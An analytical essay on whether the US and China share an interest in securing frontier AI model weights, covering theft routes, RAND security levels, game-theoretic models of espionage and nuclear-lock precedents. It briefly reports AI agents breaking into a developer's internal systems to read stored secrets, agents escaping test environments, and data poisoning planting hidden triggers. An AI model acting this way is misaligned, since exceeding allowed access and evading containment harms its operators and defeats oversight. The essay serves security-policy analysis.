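# Espionage and the shared interest of rival states in securing AI model weights

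## Model weights and the ways they are stolen

A modern AI model is stored as a large file of numbers called weights, which a computer adjusts repeatedly during training until the model's predictions fit its data. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model. A handful of companies, most of them American or Chinese, train the frontier models, which are the most capable ones at a given time. Some developers publish their weights. The others rely on weight security, the technical, physical and personnel measures that keep unauthorised people from copying the weights.

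Governments have two conflicting interests in the security of model weights. Neither Washington nor Beijing gains if a criminal gang or a terrorist group gets hold of a frontier model, yet each has intelligence services that could benefit from taking the other's. Such rivals can still bind themselves to keep weights secure only if weight security can be a common-interest commitment, one that each rival has reason to keep because both its own compliance and the other's serve it. Such a commitment needs less policing than one that a party would break whenever it could do so undetected. Whether weight security qualifies depends largely on what a stolen copy is worth, who can take one, and whether anybody would find out.

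### What a stolen copy is worth

Training is the main expense in developing a frontier AI model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organisation RAND, supplied the vocabulary for most later work. It cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It also used an estimate that running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments in which language models read and write. At that rate, the cost of training GPT-4 would have paid for more than fifteen trillion tokens of output. These figures are old, but the saving from stealing a model instead of training one has probably grown, since *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the computing power used to train frontier models grows roughly fivefold a year.

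The thief also escapes the developer's control. A company that serves its model over the internet can watch for misuse, refuse requests and close accounts, but it can't do any of this to a copy on somebody else's machines, and it can't recall the copy. RAND found that a thief needs only computing power and the model's architecture to run stolen weights. The architecture is the plan of how the model's parts connect, and the thief may be able to work it out from the weights.

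Competing with a model's maker, though, takes much more than running the model. A gang can get answers to its own questions with a few chips, but serving a national economy takes data centres full of them. The knowledge held by the maker's staff is even harder to steal. In *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, testimony to a commission of the US Congress, Lohn (2026) compared the problem to chipmaking, where someone with stolen designs for a lithography machine would still not know how to keep it running when things go wrong, because that takes decades of experience spread across teams of engineers.

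Stolen weights become outdated as the developer trains successors. In *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, StanislavKrym (2026) quotes Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American developer Anthropic, as writing in November 2026 that US companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If so, one successful theft from an American company would save a Chinese developer a year at most, and the developer would have to steal again to repeat the gain. A criminal group has no frontier model and no prospect of training one, so it would gain much more from the same file.

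### Four acts that go by the name of theft

People use "AI theft" for at least four different acts, and an agreement about one of them could leave the other three untouched.

A thief who copies the weights file gets the whole model, ready to run, without having to do the research. Frontier models run to terabytes, so the thief has to move a conspicuous amount of data, which the defender can watch for.

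Stealing algorithms and trade secrets means taking the know-how for building models. This know-how is valuable because better methods substitute for hardware. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance in language models halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Unlike a weights file, a good training method also carries over from one generation of models to the next. But it is of little use without the chips, data and engineers to apply it. Methods are also far harder to guard than weights because they sit in code, documents, chat messages and people's heads. Participants in the workshop behind the study thought that some of the most important methods could leak through an overheard phone call.

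Distillation is training one model on another's outputs, which copies some of its abilities without copying its weights. The distiller needs only access to the model, as a customer or through a customer's account. The US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI attribute this practice to Chinese companies in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). RAND lists distillation among the ways of attacking weights, but it is better treated separately in an agreement between states because the law on it is unsettled. Lohn told the commission that it is uncertain whether American statutes on computer fraud, copyright or economic espionage prohibit it.

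In unauthorised use, someone runs the developer's own copy of the weights without permission, or beyond the permission they have, but does not take the weights. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes contractors for outside vendors using Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had not released to the public, for purposes other than their assigned work. This is a real lapse, but the developer can end it by withdrawing access.

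### Attackers, routes and security levels

RAND catalogued 38 ways to steal model weights, most of which attackers have already used against other targets. They fall into a few broad routes. An insider may sell access, give it under threat, or have taken the job in order to steal. Intruders may enter the network through software flaws or with stolen passwords. A supplier of equipment, code or services may unknowingly let an attacker in, and an attacker may also gain physical access to the machines. Strong defences on one route don't make up for weak defences on another, so a company with excellent network security can still lose its weights to an employee. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed on many points but generally agreed that insiders were a serious risk.

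The defence a system needs depends on who is attacking it. RAND therefore sorted attackers into five classes by the resources behind a single operation, and matched each class with a security level, SL1 to SL5, at which a system should withstand it. The definitions below follow the wording that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reproduce.

| Level | Attackers it should withstand | Effort behind one operation | Example of a measure |
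|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person with some training, several days, up to $1,000 | A second proof of identity at login |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights stay on servers and never on staff laptops |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with access | Staff work with the weights only through software that hinders copying |
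| SL4 | Leading cyber-capable institutions, in their standard operations | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, with state resources | Hardware limits how fast data can leave the weight store |
| SL5 | The top cyber-capable institutions, in their highest-priority operations | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion, with state resources | The weight store sits on a completely isolated network |

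Each level includes the requirements of the levels below it. RAND asks for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, on the assumption that a state will have found ways through some of them that nobody else knows about. The hardware limit at SL4 can turn the size of the file to the defender's advantage, since a terabyte takes more than eleven days to send through a connection capped at one megabyte a second. Some of RAND's experts thought such limits extremely useful and easy to live with, while others thought them ineffective and ruinous for legitimate work.

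For an agreement between rivals, the step from SL3 to SL4 matters most. A developer at SL3 should be able to stop gangs, well-resourced terrorist organisations and disgruntled employees, but should not expect to stop a competent intelligence service. If outsiders are everyone except the two rival states and their authorised developers, they include other governments, and RAND places many of the world's intelligence agencies in the class that SL4, but not SL3, is meant to withstand. It cites estimates that North Korea alone spends $400 million to $800 million on cyber operations. Two rivals who wanted to keep weights from all outsiders would therefore have to aim for SL4, which would also block much of their routine espionage against each other.

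The highest levels of the scale are based more on judgement than on measurement. RAND's experts largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 require but disagreed widely about the highest levels. Some believed that the SL3 measures would be enough to hold off every attacker, while others believed that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and that reaching it would probably require help from the national security community.

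### Where leading developers stand

No developer publishes an audited score on this scale. The most specific public estimate comes from Thiergart's *Security*, an undated talk that the research organisation FAR.AI has posted online. It places most frontier developers at the end of SL2 and moving towards a solid SL3, with perhaps a few starting on SL4. Thiergart presented this as a personal estimate and stressed that the companies do not state it publicly. It deserves some weight as an informed guess. If it is roughly right, the leading companies can stop opportunists and are becoming able to stop organised crime, but they remain vulnerable to a state that makes a serious effort.

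The companies' stated aims fit that picture. An earlier version of Anthropic's safety policy committed to protecting weights against criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies and the company's own employees, but against state programmes only where they used broad, untargeted techniques. The 2026 version sets a higher standard, though for the industry as a whole. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, it names SL4 and recommends protection against insiders up to and including the chief executive. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research institute GovAI, explains the change. Anthropic now argues that some of its former commitments make sense only if other companies match them, since a company that kept them alone might fall behind. Competing developers therefore face a version of the problem their governments face.

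In the passage that StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei has since announced that Anthropic would, on its own, delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, primarily to improve its alignment and the security of its weights. He wrote that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic probably judged its existing protection good enough for its current models but too weak for the next one.

Outside assessments of the field are more critical. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with more than twenty people from industry, government and research, concludes that neither companies nor governments have yet adopted systematic security practices for AI, and that no single company can handle the threats developers face from states. Several of its authors disclose that they work for firms that sell AI security services, which is a reason to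 discount their sense of urgency a little. Events in 2026 have nonetheless supported their conclusions. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's own AI agents broke into the company's internal systems and were able to read 956 stored secrets. If software under test could do this, a skilled intruder might have been able to as well.

### What the public record can show

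The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found no confirmed, documented case of weight theft as of December 2025, and none appears to have come to light since. Weights have leaked, however. In 2024, RAND counted at least one and perhaps two cases in which the weights of a model that was leading at the time had leaked irreversibly: a language model from Meta in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in early 2024. In both cases, someone with legitimate access appears to have passed the files on.

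The absence of publicly known thefts is weak evidence that none has happened. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so nothing goes missing to alert the owner. According to RAND, most operations by skilled and persistent attackers run for years before anyone discovers them, and many of the national security experts it consulted said that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Victims may also choose not to disclose a breach. In early 2023 a hacker got into an online forum where OpenAI's staff discussed their technology. According to ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach*, the company told its employees and board but not the public, on the grounds that no customer or partner data had been stolen and that the hacker seemed to have no government ties. The law may not require disclosure either. KQED, a Californian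 broadcaster, noted in its coverage of AI agents escaping their test environments that no rules requiring public disclosure of such incidents were in force.

A victim who discovers a theft still has to work out who did it. Attribution means establishing who carried out an intrusion well enough to act on it, and meeting that standard is difficult. Evidence that satisfies an intelligence agency may be too secret to share, and a government that cannot show its evidence will struggle to hold a rival to a promise. Lee (2026), in *Dark models*, argues that AI is making Chinese cyberattacks harder to detect and punish. A thief who runs stolen weights in private and never sells access to them would leave investigators even less evidence.

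Attribution is easier when the thief is an employee. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied thousands of pages of confidential material about the chips and software in the company's AI data centres to a personal cloud account while working with two technology companies in China. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. But under American law, economic espionage requires only that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government, its agencies or its agents, so prosecutors did not have to prove that Beijing had ordered it. A complaint by one government against another would depend on whether the accused government had ordered the theft.

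## Where the shared interest ends and the incentive to spy begins

Two rival governments that agreed to "secure model weights" might be promising any of four things. Each could protect the weights held in its own country, or help the other protect its weights, for instance by warning it of an intrusion. Each could also promise not to steal the other's weights (a restraint pledge), or let the other check that it was keeping its word. A state has good reason to protect its own weights whatever its rival does, but the incentive to spy makes the other three harder.

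### Protecting one's own weights

States often can't make themselves safer without making others less safe. A navy large enough to protect a country's shipping can also raid another country's coast. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, argued that this problem nearly disappears when the measures that protect a state are useless for attack. The most obvious example was a line of forts, which can keep an army out but can't cross a border. An isolated network around a weight store is also useless for attack, so a state can build one without waiting for an agreement.

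A state may still dislike its rival securing its model weights. Jervis noted that aggressors build forts too, because a state that nobody can invade is freer to threaten others. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) treats espionage as the first tool of a state that wants to stop a rival from monopolising powerful AI, since saboteurs need to know what to target. Such a state would want its rival's projects to remain open to spying. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) describes the dilemma this creates for an American project to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Adversaries may keep pace with the project if they can spy on it, and may resort to force if they can't. But this is probably not enough reason for a state to leave its own weights exposed, because other intruders could exploit the same gaps.

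Companies may still protect weights less well than their own country would want. Better security takes money and slows work, and the developer bears all of that burden. If its weights leak, the developer loses some business, but the rest of the harm falls on the victims of criminals who use the model. The developer therefore has too little reason to spend on security, much as a factory has too little reason to clean smoke that its neighbours breathe. Lohn told the commission that American AI developers are often young companies with little experience as targets of sophisticated espionage, and that few laws require them to take security measures. Lohn proposed that Congress demand assurances that developers can protect their technology before it helps them with energy, water or finance. A government can correct this underspending through its own laws, without its rival's help.

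### What spying does to the other undertakings

There is a reasonable case for helping a rival defend itself. Jervis argued that a state cooperates more readily when it has less to fear from being cheated. On similar grounds, some American analysts thought around 1960 that both sides would gain if the Soviet Union hardened its missiles against attack. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, recount that in the early 1960s the United States also helped the Soviet Union directly by sharing basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonation. The early designs were simple enough to explain without giving away weapons secrets.

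A Soviet warhead without a lock was only a danger to the United States, but an unprotected store of Chinese model weights would also be an opportunity for American intelligence. An agency that told its rival about a flaw in the rival's software would lose its own way in. Even a warning that a criminal gang had broken into a laboratory might reveal that the agency was already inside the network. General advice would give away much less. Bucknall and colleagues think that rivals could develop common standards for protecting weights, provided they share only high-level methods and don't reveal weaknesses in their existing systems. But a laboratory under attack most needs specific warnings, which a spying agency has the most reason to withhold.

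Inspections raise a similar problem. Bucknall and colleagues point out that inspectors in a data centre could learn what security systems protect it, even if they had come to examine something else. Unless the host was confident that its rival had given up theft, it would suspect that every inspection was preparation for stealing model weights.

A restraint pledge conflicts with spying most directly, because each state would have to give up something it may value. Lohn argued that China's motives for stealing American AI were once limited but are growing. The leading models now give an advantage in cyber operations, and when Anthropic withholds a model such as Mythos, a foreign agency that wants to know what it can do has to steal it. Developers also hold long lists of unfixed software flaws. But Beijing blocks American AI services and fears dependence on foreign technology. It also has reason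 to distrust a stolen model, since in research Lohn cites, as few as 250 documents were enough to plant a hidden trigger. Lohn calls the incentives mixed, which seems fair, since ignoring these doubts would overstate the gain from theft.

### An illustrative example

A small example with invented numbers shows how two states can both want theft to stop and still both steal. Suppose the thief gains 3 from a theft and the victim loses 4. Suppose each theft also adds 5 percentage points to the chance that the weights leak to outsiders, because the thief now holds a second copy with its own guards and weaknesses, and intelligence agencies have lost control of secret tools before. Each state would lose 20 from a leak, so each theft gives each state an expected loss of 1 from leaks.

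A state that steals alone gets 3 − 1 = 2, while its victim gets −4 − 1 = −5. If both steal, each gains 3, loses 4 and bears the leak risk of two thefts, for a total of 3 − 4 − 2 = −3. In the table, state A's payoff comes first.

| | B refrains | B steals |
|---|---|---|
| **A refrains** | 0, 0 | −5, 2 |
| **A steals** | 2, −5 | −3, −3 |

A does better by stealing whether B refrains (2 instead of 0) or steals (−3 instead of −5). The same is true for B, so both steal and get −3 each, although both would have gotten 0 by refraining. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. In *The Evolution of Cooperation*, Axelrod (1984) adds the condition that the players must not be able to escape the dilemma by taking turns exploiting each other. The example meets this condition because alternating between 2 and −5 averages −1.5, which is worse than the 0 from mutual restraint.

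The dilemma disappears if leaks are dangerous enough. A thief compares its gain of 3 with its own expected loss from a leak, which is 5% of the harm a leak would do to it. Stealing is no longer worthwhile when that harm exceeds 60, because 5% of 60 is 3. Above 60, each state would refrain even if it expected the other to steal, and a pledge of restraint would hardly need policing because keeping it would serve both states' interests. Below 60, both would gain from an end to mutual theft, but neither would stop on its own, because a thief doesn't count the victim's loss of 4 or the harm a leak would do to the victim.

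Whether the actual harm from a leak exceeds the threshold depends on what outsiders could do with a frontier model and how well the thief can guard its copy. Someone who thinks a leaked model could help terrorists start a pandemic may find a harm of 60, twenty times the gain from theft, quite plausible. But if the thief believes its copy adds only a 1% chance of a leak, the threshold rises to 300. Intelligence services are likely to be confident in their own security, so the danger of a leak will probably deter them less than it should.

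Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find a similar result in a more elaborate game about racing. Two firms choose how fast to advance their AI, and a disaster that ends both firms' profits becomes more likely the further the better model gets ahead of safety research. In an equilibrium, neither firm can gain by changing course on its own. When the danger is low, the only equilibrium is for both firms to race, and when it is high, the only equilibrium is for both to hold back. In between, either outcome can be an equilibrium. They suggest that their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

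Some writers deny that rivalry over AI is a prisoner's dilemma. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) uses a table much like the one above to represent the case for racing to build AI that matches the best humans at every mental task, then rejects it. The paper argues that racing is so dangerous, even for the winner, that it might make sense only for a state certain that its rival would race. This would make the race more like Jervis's Stag Hunt, in which every hunter prefers to catch the stag together but will chase a rabbit if he expects the others to desert. In such a game, reassurance can be enough to secure cooperation. The argument applies only partly to theft. Copying a file is far less dangerous to the thief than rushing the development of a powerful AI, so a state may well want to steal even when it is sure that its rival won't.

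### Repeating the game

Rival states deal with each other repeatedly, so a state that steals today may suffer for it later. Axelrod showed that repeated interaction can make cooperation stable between purely self-interested players if they value future payoffs enough. The usual measure of this is the discount factor, δ, the weight a player gives to the next round relative to the current one. At δ = 0.9, a payoff in the next round counts for 90% of the same payoff now.

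Suppose that both states refrain until one of them detects a theft by the other, and that both then steal in every round for ever. The threat is credible because a state that went on refraining while the other stole would get −5 instead of −3. A theft brings the thief 2 at once. If the victim detects it, the thief loses 3 in every later round, which is worth 3δ + 3δ² + 3δ³ and so on, or 3δ/(1 − δ) in all. With q as the chance of detection, restraint holds if

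q × 3δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 2, which means q ≥ 2(1 − δ)/(3δ).

The required chance of detection is about 7% at δ = 0.9 and 67% at δ = 0.5. Below δ = 0.4, even certain detection would not be enough. The same thresholds apply to a thief who plans to keep stealing until the victim finds out. Detection here has to include attribution, since a victim that can't tell its rival from a criminal gang doesn't know whom to punish.

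The 7% figure depends on a punishment that never ends. Governments might not carry out such a punishment, and doing so would be very risky because one mistaken accusation would destroy the arrangement. Axelrod worried that strict retaliation can keep a feud going indefinitely and suggested answering a wrong with slightly less than its equal. However, milder punishments need better detection. If mutual theft lasted only one round before both states returned to restraint, the required chance of detection at δ = 0.9 would be 74%.

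Restraint is also harder to sustain when discovery is delayed. Suppose the victim is certain to discover the thefts, but only after the thief has stolen in every round for several rounds. With permanent punishment, states with a δ of 0.9 would still refrain if discovery took eight rounds, whereas states with a δ of 0.5 would refrain only if it took one. Fudenberg and Koh find a similar effect when a firm's progress stays hidden for longer, because the firm can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) includes the same idea in a model of an agreement to limit AI development. The first party to break the agreement has only about an even chance of winning the race that follows if the parties detect violations quickly, but its chance may be much higher if they detect them slowly. This is a serious problem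 for weights because RAND found that most operations by skilled attackers run for years before anyone notices.

Axelrod and Jervis recommend breaking a large bargain into many small ones, so that no single betrayal gains much and the next round comes soon. If a state values a payoff a year away at half as much as one today, it values a payoff six months away at about 71% as much. If the rivals reviewed each other's conduct every six months instead of every year, the chance of detection they needed in each round would fall from 67% to 28%.

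### Why a short race makes restraint harder

According to Axelrod, the future counts for less than the present because players are impatient and may not meet again. Beliefs about AI bear on the second reason. Many who favour racing expect the winner to gain what Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, following the philosopher Nick Bostrom, call a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate everyone else. The loser could then no longer punish the winner for an old theft.

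A state that values next year's payoff at 95% of this year's, and sees a 5% chance each year that the contest will end, has a δ of 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.9. If it comes to see a 47% chance, its δ falls to about 0.5, and the chance of detection needed to deter it from stealing rises from 7% to 67%, although it is no less patient. Belief in a decisive race also makes theft more valuable, because a stolen model might settle who wins. If both states think they know which round will be the last, neither has a reason to refrain from theft in that round. Neither then has a reason to refrain in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so cooperation fails from the start.

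Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the first state to build such an AI could completely dominate the others. A government that agrees should expect to face its rival for many more years, so it has more to gain from restraint. The prospects for a pledge therefore depend partly on leaders' beliefs about AI, which could change faster than any treaty.

### Unequal stakes and fading gains

The example gives both states the same payoffs. Axelrod's argument also works with unequal payoffs, but only if each player's four outcomes rank in the order of a prisoner's dilemma. The gap between a leader and a follower can change that order. Suppose the leading state would gain only 0.5 from the follower's weights. With an expected loss of 1 from leaks, stealing would leave it worse off, so it could not credibly threaten to steal in return. The follower could steal alone, receive 2 in every round and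 prefer that to mutual restraint. To get the follower to pledge restraint, the leader would have to offer it something or make a threat other than theft.

Lohn describes the two countries in a similar way. American companies race to build the most capable models, while Chinese companies aim for the widest reach with cheap models that anyone can download. American spies may still want to know what Chinese laboratories are working on, but they gain little from stealing weights that a laboratory has published or soon will. If the two sides agreed only to stop stealing weights, China would probably give up more than the United States.

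The example also gives a theft the same value in every round, but stolen weights go out of date, which favours restraint. If the thief's gain and the victim's loss were both half as large, the chance of detection needed at δ = 0.5 would drop from 67% to 20%. Repeated break-ins to get newer weights would also give the victim more chances to notice. But even a few months' advantage may seem worth stealing to a government that expects the race to be over in two years.

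### When the agency's interest is not the government's

The analysis so far treats each state as a single player that weighs all its own gains and losses. Axelrod did not think the theory needed this assumption, since a nation's choices may result from bureaucratic politics rather than a single plan. But for a restraint pledge, it matters who weighs the gains and losses. An intelligence service earns its budget and reputation from what it collects. If its stolen copy leaks, hospitals, banks and the police will bear most of the harm, and if the rival detects the theft, diplomats must deal with the consequences. In the example, the government's net gain from a theft is 2, but the service may count the full 3. It would then keep stealing even if the harm from a leak rose above 60, the point beyond which theft no longer serves the country.

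Jervis saw a similar problem in arms races. When a military-industrial complex wants weapons for its own reasons, even two states satisfied with the status quo will find it hard to cooperate. Secrecy makes the problem worse for espionage, because political leaders may know only what the service tells them about an operation. Some agencies also have divided duties. Lohn wants two centres within the NSA to help warn American AI companies of threats, while other parts of the agency break into foreign networks. An officer who learns of a flaw in software that both countries use has to choose between getting it fixed for everyone and keeping it secret for the next operation.

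Subordinates can also be more restrained than their superiors. Axelrod describes how soldiers in the trenches of the First World War, in defiance of their high commands, often avoided shooting to kill as long as the enemy did the same. The same small units faced each other for long periods, and each could tell whether the other was holding its fire. Rival intelligence services also face each other for years, but they work hard to hide their activities from each other. A government that signed a restraint pledge in good faith would therefore have to order its own service to comply and find an independent way to check that it did.

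## The case for a joint commitment to secure weights

Each state already has reason to guard the weights in its own country, so supporters of a joint commitment can start by proposing that each do more of this in return for the other doing the same. A promise not to steal weights, like the one the United States and China made about trade secrets in 2015, could come later or not at all.

### Why one country's security is not enough

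Outsiders need only one copy of a frontier model, and they can steal it from whichever country guards its weights less well. Chan describes a similar problem, "safety arbitrage", in *AI risks from non-state actors*. The essay is one of a set by American and Chinese members of an unofficial dialogue that the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run since 2019. Chan notes that American and Chinese laboratories develop the vast majority of the top models. If one country's models refuse to help with hacking or biological weapons and the other's comply, malicious groups will use the laxer ones. Similarly, a gang that can't break into a developer in San Francisco can try one in Hangzhou, and a stolen Chinese model could help it attack American hospitals almost as well as a stolen American one would.

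Each country's risk from stolen models depends partly on the other's security, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose outsiders have a 10% chance each year of stealing a frontier model from the United States and, independently, a 10% chance of stealing one from China. Their chance of getting at least one is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9, or 19%. If the United States improves its security enough to cut its own risk to 1%, the total falls to about 11%. If China then does the same, the total falls to 2%. The Chinese improvement therefore lowers the risk to the United States by about nine percentage points, slightly more than the eight it gained from its own. The real difference may be larger, because thieves blocked in one country will spend more time on the other.

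A government deciding how much security to require of its AI companies has little reason to consider the harm that a leak would do abroad. Without an agreement, both governments will probably require too little. Both would be safer if each accepted a higher standard on condition that the other met it too. Neither would gain much by skipping the basic measures, which are worth the expense for their domestic benefits alone. Each would be tempted to skimp on the most expensive measures, which cost a country more than they save it. This all assumes that both governments want frontier weights kept closed, because there is no point in securing weights that their developer is about to publish.

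The Chinese contributors to the Brookings–Tsinghua essays accept the general idea. Qi Haotian writes that preventing harm by malicious groups is a matter of shared national security, not a concession to a rival. Zheng Lefeng argues that the two countries should keep the most dangerous capabilities away from such groups, and that neither needs to constrain the other's AI development. Beijing would probably sign an agreement only on this basis, given that the United States restricts chip exports to China to protect its own lead.

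Qi also sets conditions for cooperation, which should address specific dangers, proceed in small separate steps such as the parallel adoption of basic safety practices, and leave room for economic development. A commitment on weight security could easily meet the first two conditions. The third is harder, because Qi opposes broad limits on the spread of AI capabilities, which might widen the gap between rich and poor countries. A Chinese negotiator who shared this view would want the commitment to cover only a few very dangerous models.

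Michael O'Hanlon, an American, is the most doubtful of the four contributors. He points out that computers and biological laboratories lack the large, distinctive sites that make weapons easier to control. States have never agreed on a way to verify the Biological Weapons Convention, for instance. O'Hanlon thinks that measures like Chan's will work only if the major powers act with a shared purpose. He ends by urging China and Taiwan to settle their dispute, but making control of AI depend on that would delay it for a long time.

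None of the four essays mentions model weights, and people who join such dialogues already favor talks. Their agreement shows that specialists on both sides can describe the problem in the same terms, but it is weak evidence of what either government would sign.

### What rivals could share safely

A joint commitment can require little joint work. Bucknall and colleagues distinguish coordination, in which the parties recognise a common goal and pursue it separately, from collaboration, in which they pursue it together. Two states that each promised to meet a common security standard would only be coordinating. But they would still have to agree on the standard, and technical discussions between rivals carry risks.

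Bucknall and colleagues consider four risks of cooperation. It might advance dangerous AI capabilities everywhere or help the rival catch up. It might also expose sensitive information about other matters, such as the weak points of a power grid, or give the rival an opening to do harm, for example by planting a backdoor in a shared system. They then assess four areas of work for these risks.

| Area | Example of cooperation | Main dangers |
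|---|---|---|
| Verification mechanisms | Methods for confirming how much computing power a developer used | Inspectors learn about a data centre's hardware and security; a rival builds in a way to fake compliance |
| Protocols and best practices | Common rules for reporting AI incidents | States bend the standards to their own advantage |
| Infrastructure | A shared computing cluster for safety research | A partner tampers with the cluster or uses it to build harmful systems |
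| Evaluation methods | Joint tests of what a model can do | Testers reveal techniques that bring out a model's full abilities |

They conclude that rivals can cooperate more easily on verification mechanisms and protocols than on infrastructure and evaluation. Protocols do well on all four tests because drafting them mostly means writing down what everybody already knows, and doesn't require access to anybody else's systems.

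Bucknall and colleagues classify standards for securing weights as protocols. Researchers from both countries would work on methods that anyone could use. These might include cryptographic techniques designed for very large files, common specifications for hardware security modules (tamper-resistant devices that hold cryptographic keys), and ways for a third party to confirm that a developer has suitable protections without seeing the weights. Bucknall and colleagues cite cryptography as a precedent, since countries have agreed on international standards for security devices while building and running their own devices.

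The proposal is sensible, but it is riskier than its classification as a protocol suggests. A written rule that weights should stay off staff laptops is a protocol, but jointly designing new cryptography or an inspection method is closer to what Bucknall and colleagues call verification. They warn that a rival might insert a hidden flaw in verification tools. They recommend developing such tools in the open and paying large rewards to people who find flaws, which would help here too.

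Their tests also leave out what a country's own spies would lose if a rival's defences improved. The tests cover only what the rival might learn or do through cooperation. An American official might therefore be satisfied on all four and still face an objection from the NSA.

RAND, which also devised the security levels, takes a more cautious view of technical work in *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025). The commentary advises American officials to stick to topics such as risk management and incident reporting, because many safety techniques also make AI more capable. A test of whether a model can attack computer networks, for example, could help someone train a model to do so. The commentary argues that even if Chinese researchers would soon discover the same things themselves, a lead of a few months may be valuable. It adds that the United States might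 learn from China about incident reporting, since all three of China's existing regulations on AI systems required some form of it.

The commentary does not discuss weights, and its main objection applies to them only weakly, because storing a model on an isolated network doesn't make it more capable. The commentary also raises a subtler worry that does apply, that safety measures may encourage risk-taking, as seatbelts and brakes may encourage people to drive faster. A government that trusted its security might be more willing to build a dangerous model. But if it was going to build the model anyway, its rivals would be better off if it secured the weights.

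### Locks for nuclear weapons

Governments have faced a similar choice before. The United States gave the Soviet Union the basic designs for permissive action links, which are locks on nuclear weapons that open only with the right code. A stolen or misused Soviet weapon might have hit an American city, so the United States also benefited from locks on Soviet weapons.

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding studied this and other cases in *Keep your enemies safer* (2024) and found that rivals can transfer simple safety methods more easily than complex ones. An engineer can explain the principle of a simple lock in conversation, and the other side can build its own version. But if a lock works through the inner parts of a warhead, engineers can hardly explain how to fit it without discussing the warhead's design.

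Hecker (2026) recounts in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* that the United States denied China the same help. In 1982 Harold Agnew, a former director of the American nuclear weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, visited China's nuclear test site and brought home a request for permissive action links. The US Department of Energy refused, saying the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty did not allow it. Agnew thought the refusal very short-sighted. By 1994 Hecker, who then directed Los Alamos, and his colleagues suspected that China might have gotten such help from Russia instead.

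RAND draws a different lesson from these cases in its commentary. American and Soviet experts had dealt with each other before the United States shared the locks, but a lack of earlier contact hindered sharing with China and later with Pakistan. American officials also feared that better locks would encourage Pakistan's army to keep its weapons ready for use. If the commentary is right, rival states should start talking about weight security before they urgently need to.

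Many protections for weights are at least as simple as the early locks. For example, a rule that data may leave the weight store at no more than one megabyte a second can be explained in one sentence. The 2024 RAND study that lists such measures is public, so no treaty is needed to share them, though a treaty could require their use. Defences against the best intelligence services are harder to share because they depend on details of chips, software and buildings that no developer would show a rival. Ding's finding therefore suggests that cooperation will be easiest on defences against gangs and hardest on defences against states. This only partly helps a commitment aimed at outsiders, because a standard that stopped only gangs would leave the weights exposed to states such as North Korea.

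### The laboratory exchanges of the 1990s

The closest precedent for joint work on weight security is a programme in which American and Chinese nuclear laboratories cooperated on guarding nuclear material. Hecker's account is the most detailed available from a participant, though he helped create the programme and believes ending it was a mistake.

After the Soviet Union collapsed, American laboratories helped Russian laboratories secure nuclear weapons and material, and Hecker wanted to know whether China had similar problems. In March 1994 he visited the China Institute of Atomic Energy, a civilian laboratory in Beijing, and found that safety and security practices were lax or non-existent. Chinese weapons scientists also wanted to work with the Americans on basic physics and warhead safety. The State Department approved a programme that July but limited it to non-proliferation and safeguards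 for nuclear material. Officials from six agencies supervised it, and many of them were worried about Chinese espionage.

Workshops began in 1996 and joint projects in 1997. In June 1998 specialists from both countries spent a week at the Beijing institute, where they showed Chinese officials how to combine technologies for protecting, controlling and accounting for nuclear material into a single system.

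The two countries gathered intelligence on each other throughout. Of the five Americans who toured China's test site and weapons laboratories in 1990, three had links to foreign intelligence analysis, and their hosts knew that only the other two were fully fledged weapons scientists. In October 1994, while Hecker's delegation was visiting the main Chinese weapons laboratory in Mianyang, the laboratory carried out a nuclear test elsewhere without telling them. This history suggests that rivals can cooperate on security without first ending their spying.

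A spying scandal still ended the programme. In 1995 an informant gave the CIA evidence that China had detailed information about American warheads, including the W-88, which arms submarine missiles. In 1999 a House of Representatives committee chaired by Christopher Cox concluded that China had stolen design information on the most advanced American warheads, and *The New York Times* reported a breach at Los Alamos. The government held Wen Ho Lee, a scientist from the laboratory, in solitary confinement but never charged him with espionage. Lee pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling restricted information, and the judge apologised to him.

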